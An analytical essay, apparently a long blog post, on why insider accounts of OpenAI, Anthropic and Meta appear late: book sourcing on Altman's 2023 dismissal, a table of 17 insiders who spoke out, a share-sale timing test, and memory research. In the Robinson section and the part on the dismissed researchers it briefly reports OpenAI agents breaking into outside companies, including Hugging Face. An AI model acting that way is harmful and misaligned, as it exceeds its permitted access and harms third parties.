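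Hagey's book was not flattering to Altman, even though he helped with it. She reported that a dozen senior leaders at Loopt, the location-sharing company he founded as a student, called for his replacement as chief executive, and that managers there complained he sometimes said things that were not true. Altman had publicly described Hagey as an author trying to get things right, which makes it harder for him to dismiss her findings.

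### What the books added about November 2023

The main charge against Altman was public before 2025. In early December 2023, The New Yorker reported that some directors thought he had misrepresented their views to one another while trying to remove Helen Toner from the board. By January, Hagey's own newspaper, The Wall Street Journal, had devoted the last episode of its podcast series *Artificial* (2024) to the firing. In March 2024, The New York Times reported that Mira Murati had taken concerns about Altman to the board. In an interview two months later, covered in Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024), Toner said that two executives, whom she did not name, had given the directors screenshots and described a toxic atmosphere.

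Hagey described specific incidents behind these general charges. Her article covered five of the six matters listed in Tasha McCauley's deposition and added some details. It named Ilya Sutskever as the person Altman had misled about McCauley's view of Toner, and it reported that Toner had discovered the safety board had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements. Hagey also wrote that after Murati criticised his management, Altman brought the head of personnel to their private meetings until she agreed not to take her feedback to the board. He had promised both Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research.

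She also explained why the directors gave no examples of Altman's dishonesty during the week of the crisis, even as the staff turned against them. Much of their evidence had come from Murati, and they kept quiet largely to protect her. Their silence therefore had a cause unrelated to their own money or contracts. The directors had not told Murati why they were dismissing Altman, and she soon sided with the staff, so their silence did not help them.

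Transformer judged that Hao corroborated almost all of this and often expanded on it. She wrote that several senior executives had described Altman's behaviour as abuse and manipulation, and that he seemed to lie even while the directors were confronting him about lying. She attributed the complaint to a larger group of executives rather than a few people, but readers cannot tell how many of them experienced the same events first-hand.

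The two books were not independent of each other, so Transformer's view that together they "put the matter to rest" is too strong. Hagey and Hao appear to have relied on many of the same people, and those people had shared evidence in 2023. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his 52-page memo came from Murati, and that he had not spoken to the other colleagues whose experiences it described. He also said he had since realised that his knowledge of one claim, about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, was second-hand. An allegation that appears in the memo, Hagey's article and Hao's book may therefore come from Murati's evidence in all three.

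A screenshot is better evidence than a rumour that has passed through the same number of people, because it preserves what someone wrote at the time, even if one person chose which messages to copy.

The books differ more in how they interpret the evidence. Hagey treats the dismissal as part of Altman's career. Hao treats OpenAI as a modern empire that takes labour and resources from poorer countries. A year after publication, she told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that resistance to the big AI companies was growing. Deck found her history of the company meticulous, while Transformer's reviewer praised the reporting but thought polemic often undermined it. Because Hagey and Hao tell nearly the same story about the dismissal despite their different views of OpenAI, neither is likely to have invented it to fit a thesis.

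### Hagey's article in Sutskever's deposition

Sutskever is one of the few people described in a book who have answered questions about it under oath. On 1 October 2025, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo handed him Hagey's article of 28 March, and Sutskever said he was not familiar with it. Later that day OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked him about two of the article's statements. He also told her that he had not spoken to Hagey for the article and did not know who had.

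| Hagey's article | Sutskever's answer |
|---|---|
| He had been waiting until the make-up of the board would allow Altman's replacement | "Yes" |
| He was astounded by the staff's reaction, having expected them to cheer | "I had not expected them to cheer", but he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way" |

Hagey was right about the wait without having interviewed him. His correction about the cheering is small but important. If he expected indifference rather than cheers, he thought the staff had no strong opinion of their chief executive, not that they shared his own low one. Either way, he badly misjudged the staff, who within three days were threatening to leave.

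His answer does not prove that Hagey's source was wrong. Sutskever was recalling his expectations almost two years later, when the idea that staff might have cheered had become embarrassing. He may have said something in November 2023 that a colleague remembered better than he did, or the colleague may have guessed his thoughts from his expression. Readers cannot tell which happened without knowing who the source was and when that person spoke to Hagey. An author's description of the private expectations of someone she did not interview is best read as another person's impression.

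The article may also have influenced later testimony. McCauley gave her deposition in 2025, probably after the article came out, and the lawyer who asked her about the six matters may have taken five of them from Hagey. McCauley may also have been one of Hagey's sources, in which case the article and the deposition both give her account.

### A memoir from Meta

*Careless People* is Sarah Wynn-Williams's first-hand account of working on public policy at Facebook, now Meta. Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked there from 2011 until the company dismissed her in 2017. The book describes the conduct of Facebook's leaders and the company's efforts to enter China. It came out on 11 March 2025, more than seven years after she left, when some of the events in it were well over a decade old.

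Wynn-Williams's severance agreement forbade her to disparage Meta. The publisher, Flatiron Books, announced her memoir only days before it went on sale, which left Meta little time to stop it. Meta went to arbitration, and on 12 March 2025 an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and, as far as she could, to prevent its further distribution. The order did not bind Flatiron, which kept selling the book. The arbitrator based the order on her contract and did not decide whether her account was true. In September, the British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

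Meta called the book a mixture of old, already reported claims and false accusations against its executives. It said it had dismissed its author for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that a 2017 investigation had found her allegations of harassment misleading and unfounded. A spokesman complained that she had concealed the project, avoided the usual fact-checking and rushed the book out after waiting eight years. Macmillan, the publisher's parent company, replied that it had vetted the book thoroughly.

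The complaint about fact-checking has some merit. Authors normally put allegations to the people accused, who may have evidence that changes the story. But asking Meta for comment would have revealed the book to a company that could use her contract against her, and soon did. A non-disparagement agreement can therefore delay an account and also make it less reliable, because it gives the author a reason not to ask the people accused for comment.

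None of the money explanations fits her timing well. Facebook went public in 2012, so she could sell vested shares long before 2025. The agreement may explain some years of silence, but it was still in force when she published. She had also filed a complaint with the SEC in April 2024, so for the part of her account it covered, the publication date overstates how long she waited by 11 months.

### Books and investigations of 2026

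In early April 2026, more than 28 months after the dismissal, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The blog post *New Yorker investigation into Sam Altman and the 2023 OpenAI board firing* reports that they interviewed over 100 people, reviewed more than 200 pages of internal documents and worked on the piece for 18 months. They must have started around October 2024. Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026) summarised the investigation as portraying Altman as a chronic liar.

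By then the directors' complaints were familiar from the books and depositions, but the law firm WilmerHale's inquiry into Altman's dismissal was less so. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary that seems to condense the New Yorker article, reports that the departing directors had agreed to leave only if there was an independent investigation. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. The investigators did not at first contact some key figures, and they appeared to look for clear crimes rather than examine the doubts about Altman's integrity that had led to his dismissal. They wrote no report and gave only an oral briefing to two directors, Larry Summers and Bret Taylor.

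The inquiry ended in March 2024, so these allegations took about two years to come out. They also make the other late accounts more valuable. If WilmerHale had published a full report, historians could compare the memories of Murati, Toner and Sutskever with what each told investigators within months of the events. Without one, they depend much more on books, leaks and lawsuits.

Kevin Roose, a former New York Times columnist, covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *The AGI Chronicles* (2026). He says the book draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at the three companies. According to NetGalley, a site that supplies advance copies to reviewers, he also used unpublished company documents. If he divided the interviews evenly, he had about 50 for each company, a third of what Hao had for OpenAI alone. But he could compare what people at rival companies said about the same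 quarrel.

As is usual for a book launch, The Atlantic ran an excerpt and Roose gave interviews about what he had learned, including one for CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) observed that insiders had spent recent months warning that AI could escape human control, but that Roose showed the industry's billionaire executives had been fighting about that possibility for a decade or more. Jacob Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers voice their fears in private was striking news in September 2026. Roose's history suggests that it reflected an old argument reaching a larger audience more than a sudden change of mind inside the companies.

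| Work | Published | Months after the dismissal | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagey's article | 28 March 2025 | 16 | Dozens of interviews with insiders |
| *The Optimist* | 20 May 2025 | 18 | Hundreds of interviews, including with Altman |
| *Empire of AI* | 20 May 2025 | 18 | Over 300 interviews, about 150 of them with OpenAI staff |
| New Yorker investigation | April 2026 | 28 | Over 100 sources |
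| *The AGI Chronicles* | Autumn 2026 | About 35 | Over 150 interviews at three companies |

Journalists can publish insiders' words much sooner when the company wants them published. In August 2026 OpenAI's leaders gave extensive interviews for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a long TIME article about their vision for the company. Such accounts appear with almost no delay because the speakers need neither anonymity nor a lawyer. But the speakers also choose what to discuss, so promptness alone doesn't make these accounts more trustworthy than a late, unauthorised book.

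### What an author gains and loses by waiting

Hagey and Hao both benefited from time. OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement terms six months after the dismissal, so a book finished in April 2024 would have missed anything those people felt free to add afterwards. Hao's schedule also allowed her to ask people to repeat quotations months apart. Sources who refuse to talk to the first reporter who calls may talk to a later one who already knows much of the story and has the documents.

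The large interview totals printed on book covers reflect an author's effort fairly well, but they are a poor measure of the support for any one scene. Hao's 90 insiders cannot all have been present when Altman spoke to Sutskever about McCauley, and the support for that claim depends on how many were.

Waiting also leaves the public without useful information. In the best-known example, President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in February 2020 that the new coronavirus was far deadlier than flu, while playing down the danger in public. Woodward published this in September, with his book *Rage*, and critics argued that people could have used the information in the spring. He replied that he had needed time to find out whether what Trump told him was true. Similarly, for 16 months, people deciding whether to work for Altman, invest in OpenAI or regulate it lacked most of the details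 in Hagey's article.

An author who knows how events turned out may also select earlier events that fit the outcome. Transformer admired how consistent Altman's character seemed in Hagey's telling, and found his early career full of episodes "oddly reminiscent" of what later happened at OpenAI. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, any biographer would have searched his past for accusations of dishonesty, and would have had less reason to look for colleagues who had always found him straightforward. The Loopt complaints may well reveal a lasting habit, but if he had never been dismissed, a biographer might have covered the same quarrels at a small start-up in a paragraph about an inexperienced founder.

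Reporters can partly avoid this problem by publishing urgent facts as news and keeping the longer history for the book. Hao did this in an Atlantic article published two days after the dismissal. This works only if the sources agree, since some may have spoken on condition that nothing appears before the book.

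## Testing whether accounts wait for money

Almost any single case can fit the money hypothesis. When David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team and criticised the company in The Atlantic in October 2026, the Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) collected readers' reactions. One person on X proposed that anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. A commenter on the forum Hacker News joked that Robinson had made enough money from AI to say what he liked about it.

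Neither reader knew whether Robinson had sold anything. A better test is to choose cases without regard to when anyone could sell shares, then compare the cases' dates with the dates of share sales.

### The rule and the cases

The table covers people who worked at or sat on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic and who publicly described or criticised the company's conduct under their own names between November 2023 and October 2026. Each person appears once, with their first substantial account. The nearest share sale is the one closest to publication, before or after, at a company whose shares the person held or might have held.

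The table excludes testimony under subpoena because lawyers chose its date, which rules out Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. It also excludes anonymous sources, interviews for books, and staff of other companies, such as Sarah Wynn-Williams of Meta. Leaked papers are excluded too, including memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei that featured in the New Yorker investigation, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei had left OpenAI more than five years before that investigation. These exclusions remove several of the longest waits, so the table makes insiders look quicker to speak than they are.

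| Insider | Event | Left | Published | Lag | Known equity | Nearest share sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner, OpenAI | Altman's dismissal, 17 November 2023 | November 2023 | 28 May 2024 | 193 days | None | February or March 2024 |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Long dispute over priorities | May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | February or March 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Gradual loss of trust | By May 2024 | May 2024 | Unknown | Nearly $2 million, vested | February or March 2024 |
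| Suchir Balaji, OpenAI | Use of copyrighted work | August 2024 | October 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | December 2024 |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Gaps in readiness for AGI | October 2024 | October 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | December 2024 |
| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI | Changes in culture | November 2024 | November 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | December 2024 |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | Race to AGI | Mid-November 2024 | 27 January 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | December 2024 |
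| Todor Markov, OpenAI | Altman's denial, May 2024 | Unknown | 11 April 2025 | About 11 months | Large part of his savings | December 2024 |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Pressure on values | February 2026 | 9 February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | April 2026 |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | Days or weeks | Unknown | October 2025 |
| Andrew Ho, OpenAI | Spending and complacency | 29 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Unknown | About $700,000 | August 2026 |
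| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Racing at both companies | 8 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | At most four months for Anthropic | None vested at Anthropic; some in OpenAI | August 2026 (OpenAI) |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | No plan for superintelligence | Still employed | 9 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | November 2026 (listing) |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | Haste between launches | By October 2026 | 3 October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | August 2026 |
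| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | Their dismissal, about 1 October 2026 | About 1 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | About a week | Unknown | August 2026 |

Of the 17 accounts, seven have an event that can be dated well enough to give a lag, or at least an upper limit on it. The time between leaving and speaking is easier to find. Twelve people spoke while still employed or, as far as the dates show, within about a week of leaving. Balaji and Adler waited two months or a little more, and Toner waited six months. Kokotajlo's and Markov's waits are unknown.

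Someone who speaks publicly on the day they resign may still have waited for money, because they could have spent years vesting shares first. The individual cases help in judging how likely that is.

### People who spoke as they left

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led its Superalignment team with Sutskever. The team worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. On 17 May 2024, Leike explained on X why he had resigned. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team.

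Sutskever, the team's other head, had announced his exit three days earlier. He did not criticise the company, and his farewell post said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial".

Leike posted while critics still risked losing their vested equity, five days before OpenAI announced that it was dropping its non-disparagement terms. It is not known how much he had at stake or whether he had signed anything.

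Steven Adler's case fits the money hypothesis better. He worked on OpenAI's safety research for four years, the usual time for a first grant to vest in full. He quit in mid-November 2024 and announced it on 27 January 2025, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'*. Nolan (2025) reported that Adler called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble".

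The sale to SoftBank came in between, and someone with Adler's length of service could probably have taken part. He spoke 34 days after the deadline for sellers. These are roughly the dates one would expect if insiders vest, sell and then talk.

There is no evidence that he sold, though, and he may have wanted time off first. BGR noted that his post coincided with the market panic over DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a cheap and capable model whose app had just become the most popular in Apple's store, so a warning about an AI race was timely. His post was also mostly about the industry, and it is hard to see what OpenAI could have held against him in it.

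Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes two researchers who resigned in public within three days of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter on X on 9 February. He warned of several "interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry. The letter is of limited use as an insider account because it mentions pressure without describing a decision that anyone could check.

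Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay that Wednesday. She objected to the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT, arguing that users had confided in it on an unprecedented scale. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from affecting answers. Hitzig thought the promises would not last, because the company was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She was objecting to something OpenAI was doing that month, so her knowledge of it must have been recent.

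Neither person's shareholding is public. The timing of Sharma's exit is still informative, because he left about two months before Anthropic's largest employee share sale closed in April, and the plan for the sale was in the news that February. If he qualified for the sale and wanted cash, he had a reason to stay quiet until spring.

### David Robinson's essay

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026) and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

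In his essay of 3 October 2026, Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer worked as AI grew more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him praising his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but saying that OpenAI was not taking the care he thought necessary "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where several layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. A week later he told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

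OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It did not dispute his description of the pace.

On a standard four-year schedule, seven eighths of his first grant would have vested by the time he left, and he would have given up the rest. He had also been at the company long enough to be eligible for the October 2025 share sale, and the sale reported in August 2026 came about two months before his essay. He could therefore be the rich man in the Hacker News joke. He could equally have sold nothing and left because OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outside companies that summer. His essay uses the most serious of these attacks, on the AI software company Hugging Face, as an example of the industry's habits. The essay's early October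 timing fits either explanation.

### Three dismissed researchers and OpenAI's reply

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's reason when the news broke. On 8 October, the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety leaders, and each gave their own account on X.

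Two of the fired OpenAI employees had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI had let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their technical contact. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

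Balesni said that on his exit call OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied it, called the dismissals pretextual and invited the company to write to him with any specific concern. OpenAI said it dismissed Wang because she had opened an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

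In their open letter, the fired safety researchers asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and let its safety staff talk openly with safety staff elsewhere. Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that they feared a "chilling" effect on their colleagues still at the company.

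OpenAI disputed almost everything except the recommendations. It said in a public statement that a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive information (The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid 'suspicious' exit claims*, 2026). It told NPR that all three researchers had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo described by Forlini in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

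Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI has not published what information the three mishandled. According to ifanr, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, who had left in July, made the same point. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but said the kind of information mattered a great deal when the company was taking such a serious step.

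The three did not choose when to leave, so their exit dates are not evidence about vesting. The case bears on the money hypothesis only through their choice to speak within days. But they had a pressing reason to speak quickly, because OpenAI had already accused them in the press and Wang had heard that people inside the company were spreading rumours to discredit them. People defending their reputations may speak sooner than people with something to reveal.

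### People who spoke without leaving

Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon's post the next day and kept his job. He put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, which is a forecast. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. That second remark is an insider account, and it was awkward for Anthropic, which sold shares to the public 70 days later. His holding is unknown, but any Anthropic shares he had were not yet publicly traded when he wrote.

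Other employees have spoken less openly. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on leaked messages from OpenAI's internal Slack. On 1 June 2026 Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post on AI policy. The post distanced OpenAI from Leading the Future, a political fund to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million. At a meeting in May, employees had pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's links with the fund. One of them told Transformer that the meeting was tense, as reported in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

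This dispute therefore has two dates. An employee talked to Transformer within weeks, but the Slack messages came out on 2 October, four months after Kwon's preview. OpenAI's $7 billion share buyback took place in the meantime. A researcher who counted only the date of the leak would class it as an account that followed a sale, although staff had argued with their own president in writing before the buyback. Nobody has named the person who passed on the messages, and that person may have waited for the money.

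In July, after the Hugging Face attack, over a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed their names to an open letter calling for slower development. The letter is not in the table because it proposes a policy and does not describe what any company did. But most of the signatories presumably held shares, which slower development could make less valuable.

### Helen Toner's six months

Toner is the nearest thing to a control group, because she was an independent director of OpenAI, and those directors reportedly held no equity. Of the 15 people whose wait can be estimated, she took the longest to speak. If money were the main cause of delay, she should have been among the first.

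She probably waited for legal reasons for much of that time. WilmerHale's inquiry into the dismissal ran until March 2024, which accounts for about four of the six months. She recorded the interview a few weeks before it came out on 28 May, which leaves perhaps a month of the delay unexplained.

Toner's case cannot show how long people without shares usually wait. She also had worries that a researcher would not, including her duties as a director and the chance of a lawsuit. But she stayed quiet for six months without holding any shares, so when an insider with millions in shares waits that long, the wait alone does not show that money was the reason.

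### Do accounts cluster after share sales?

If insiders wait for cash, more accounts should appear in the months just after a share sale than would by chance. Suppose 6 of the 36 months in the period fall just after a sale. An account whose date is unrelated to share sales then has a one in six chance of appearing in one of those months, so about 2 of 12 such accounts should appear in them. The chance that exactly *k* do is C(12, *k*) × (1/6)^*k* × (5/6)^(12 − *k*), where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* accounts from 12. Adding this up for 0 to 4 accounts gives 96%, so five or more would appear in those months by chance about 4% of the time. Most researchers would take five or more as a sign of a real pattern.

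The same calculation works for OpenAI, which completed four share sales in the 36 months from November 2023 to October 2026. The two calendar months after each sale add up to 8 of the 36 months. Fourteen people in the table held OpenAI shares, or probably did. The count leaves out Toner, Sharma and Hubinger.

Anyone doing the count must first decide whether to date the end of OpenAI's third sale to February or March 2024, since sources differ. They must also decide whether to include the three dismissed researchers. There is a good argument for excluding them, because they did not choose the month in which they left.

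| Third sale ended | The three dismissed researchers | Accounts after a sale | Expected by chance | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Excluded | 3 of 11 | 2.4 | 46% |
| February 2024 | Included | 6 of 14 | 3.1 | 7% |
| March 2024 | Excluded | 5 of 11 | 2.4 | 8% |
| March 2024 | Included | 8 of 14 | 3.1 | 0.5% |

The results range from no evidence to what looks like strong evidence, depending on a one-month difference in a date and on how to treat a single round of dismissals. They are too fragile to support the hypothesis. They also depend on when the latest sale closed. The sale was reported in August 2026, but if it closed in July, the four accounts from October fall outside the two-month window.

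The lowest figures also depend on the false assumption that each person picks a date independently. Balesni, Korbak and Wang published together, and they, Coxon and Robinson all spoke soon after the Hugging Face attack, which would have drawn out critics whether or not OpenAI had just bought back shares.

Checking the months before a sale avoids some of these problems. Someone waiting for cash should be quietest then, when the money is closest. Yet three people criticised OpenAI in October and November 2024, just before the SoftBank sale. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, covered two of them: Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for AGI, and Suchir Balaji, a former researcher who accused it of infringing copyright. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, followed with a post about changes in the company's culture,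 according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Andrew Ho spoke shortly before news of the 2026 buyback, though he could not sell until a listing.

Counting the two months before each of the four sales, four accounts appeared in eight months. Excluding the dismissed researchers, three or five appeared in the eight months after the sales. Brundage and the others may not have known a sale was so close, but OpenAI had told staff it would try to hold one a year, and the last had ended in the spring.

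The October 2025 sale also fits the hypothesis poorly. It was by far the largest payout OpenAI's staff had received until then, but none of the accounts in the table appeared in the next three months.

People waiting for their shares to vest, rather than for a chance to sell them, would resign just after a cliff or at the end of a four-year grant. Adler's four years fit that pattern, but Robinson left six months before the four-year point and Coxon left two months before his cliff. Mills was thinking mainly of Google's researchers when she suggested that earlier critics had vested first. Google is publicly traded, so its staff can normally sell shares once they vest, and her suggestion can't be tested with a table built around private share sales.

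If fear of a clawback kept former staff quiet, more of them should have spoken after late May 2024, when OpenAI released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements. Of the 14 shareholders, 12 spoke after that date. But 29 of the 36 months also came after it, so we would expect about 11 by chance.

The accounts cluster in time, but not clearly around payouts. Nine of the 17 came out in three months: May 2024, September 2026 and October 2026. Each of those months had a public scandal or a much-discussed resignation that made it easier for critics to get attention. Choosing the busiest months after the fact exaggerates the pattern, and three of the nine accounts came out when they did because of a dismissal. Even so, insiders seem more willing to speak when others are speaking than when they cash out their shares.

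### Why recent events seem to produce quick accounts

The finding that 12 of 17 accounts were quick may suggest that insiders no longer wait, partly because of when the count was made. By the end of November, any account of something that happened in July 2026 must have appeared within about four months of the event. Slower accounts do not exist yet.

A sample collected too early misses the slowest accounts, a problem statisticians call right truncation. Suppose insiders take 0, 1, 2 or 3 years to speak, and each lag is equally common, so the true average is 1.5 years. One year after the event, only the half with lags of 0 and 1 have spoken, and their average lag is 0.5 years. After two years, three quarters have spoken, with an average of 1 year. The observed average reaches 1.5 years only after three years, even though the insiders behaved the same way throughout.

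The statisticians John Kalbfleisch and Jerald Lawless studied this problem in 1989 with data on people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions. Doctors could trace the date of infection only for patients who had already developed AIDS, so recent infections appeared in the records only if the disease had come on quickly. Kalbfleisch and Lawless showed how to correct for this within the period the data cover, but no method can determine from such data alone how many cases have a longer delay. Likewise, if some people at OpenAI in 2023 will take ten years to speak, no one can work out how many from what is published by 2026.

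The average lag between Altman's dismissal and the accounts of it has risen as later accounts appeared. Toner's interview came after 6 months, Keach Hagey's article after 16, Sutskever's deposition after 24, the other directors' depositions after 26 and the New Yorker investigation after 28. The average for the accounts available was 6 months in June 2024, 15 by the end of 2025 and 20 by April 2026. It will rise again if anyone involved publishes a memoir.

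One way around the problem is to compare the accounts published within the same period after each event. None of the table's accounts of the dismissal appeared within three months of it. Robinson, Balesni and Korbak all wrote about the Hugging Face attack, or the inquiry into it, within about three months of the first news reports. By this measure, insiders were quicker in 2026. But the comparison covers only one boardroom quarrel, in which the directors kept their evidence secret, and one hack that outside investigators had already described in public.

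### Private reports, unvested grants and people who never spoke

The table records when the public heard something, which may be long after an insider first said it. Leike had argued with OpenAI's leaders for some time before he posted. The table also omits warnings made through internal channels or to regulators, and such channels have become more common since California's SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, points out that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. When an employee raises an incident internally, the public hears nothing, whether or not the problem gets fixed.

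The equity column is the weakest, with entries for only Toner, Kokotajlo, Markov, Ho and Coxon. All five spoke with nothing to gain from the company's shares, or at some risk to what they had. This is weak evidence against the money hypothesis, because people who have given up shares or put them at risk have a reason to mention it, while people who have just sold $10 million of them do not. The value of unvested grants is missing for everyone, even Coxon, so the amount each person gave up by leaving early is unknown. The disclosure rule that readers demanded of Robinson would fill much of this gap, though only for people who speak.

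The table leaves out people who left and said nothing critical. Gizmodo's list of safety leaders who left OpenAI up to July 2026 includes Andrea Vallone, who led research on mental health, and Johannes Heidecke, who ran several safety teams. Neither is known to have given a critical account. Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left with friendly posts in the same week as Sharma and Hitzig. They may have had no complaints, or they may have kept quiet because they held valuable shares.

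The money hypothesis is as much about the people who stayed silent as about the 17 who spoke. Testing it properly would require a list of everyone who could have sold shares in, for example, October 2025, showing what each person sold and whether they knew of anything worth reporting. OpenAI has the sales information, but nobody has a record of which of these people knew of something worth reporting.

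## What years of delay do to memory

Ilya Sutskever explained Sam Altman's dismissal under oath 684 days after voting for it. Insiders may wait that long because of money, contracts or lawyers, but their memories change in the meantime.

Years of delay can distort even an honest witness's memory in four ways. People forget details. Once they know how events turned out, they struggle to recall how uncertain things looked at the time. When their opinions change, they tend to assume they always held the new ones. They also hear other people's versions of the same events and may later mistake parts of them for their own memories.

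### Forgetting details while staying confident

Much of the research on long delays concerns flashbulb memories, vivid and lasting memories of how someone heard about a surprising public event. *Flashbulb Memory* (Talarico, 2024) reports that these memories contain errors as often as ordinary ones, but people trust them more.

For *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories* (2003), Talarico and Rubin asked 54 Duke University students on 12 September 2001 to write down how they had first heard about the previous day's attacks, along with their memory of a recent everyday event. They tested the students again 1, 6 or 32 weeks later. Both memories had become less consistent with the first version, to a similar degree, but the students' belief in their own accuracy fell only for the everyday event. Students who had reacted more strongly to the attacks later felt surer of their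 memories of them, although those memories were no more consistent.

The longest of these studies is *A ten-year follow-up of a study of memory for the attack*, in which Hirst and colleagues (2015) surveyed people across the United States within a week of the September 11 attacks and again after 11, 25 and 119 months. People forgot a lot in the first year and little more in the next nine, but their confidence in their memories stayed high throughout.

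If insiders forget in the same way, most of the loss happens before anyone would call their account late, and a deposition after two years might be hardly less accurate than an interview after one. That is far from certain, because these studies tested how people remember hearing about something that happened to others. Sutskever helped to plan the event he described and had thought about it for at least a year beforehand, which may have preserved more of it. The finding about confidence is probably safer to apply to him and other insiders, whose certainty about a dramatic day may reflect how dramatic they found it and not how accurately they remember it.

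### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes the bias as people's tendency to find an event more predictable once they know it happened. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 scholarly papers on it and distinguish three forms. A hypothetical director who voted to dismiss Altman and then watched the staff revolt might misremember a past forecast ("I said they would revolt"), see the outcome as inevitable ("They were bound to revolt"), or overrate their own foresight ("I knew they would revolt").

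*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they did not know, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%.

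That was the largest gap in the experiment. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, people who had learned of an outcome judged it more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The effect did not depend on whether the reported outcome was the true one. He then told a new set of students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high.

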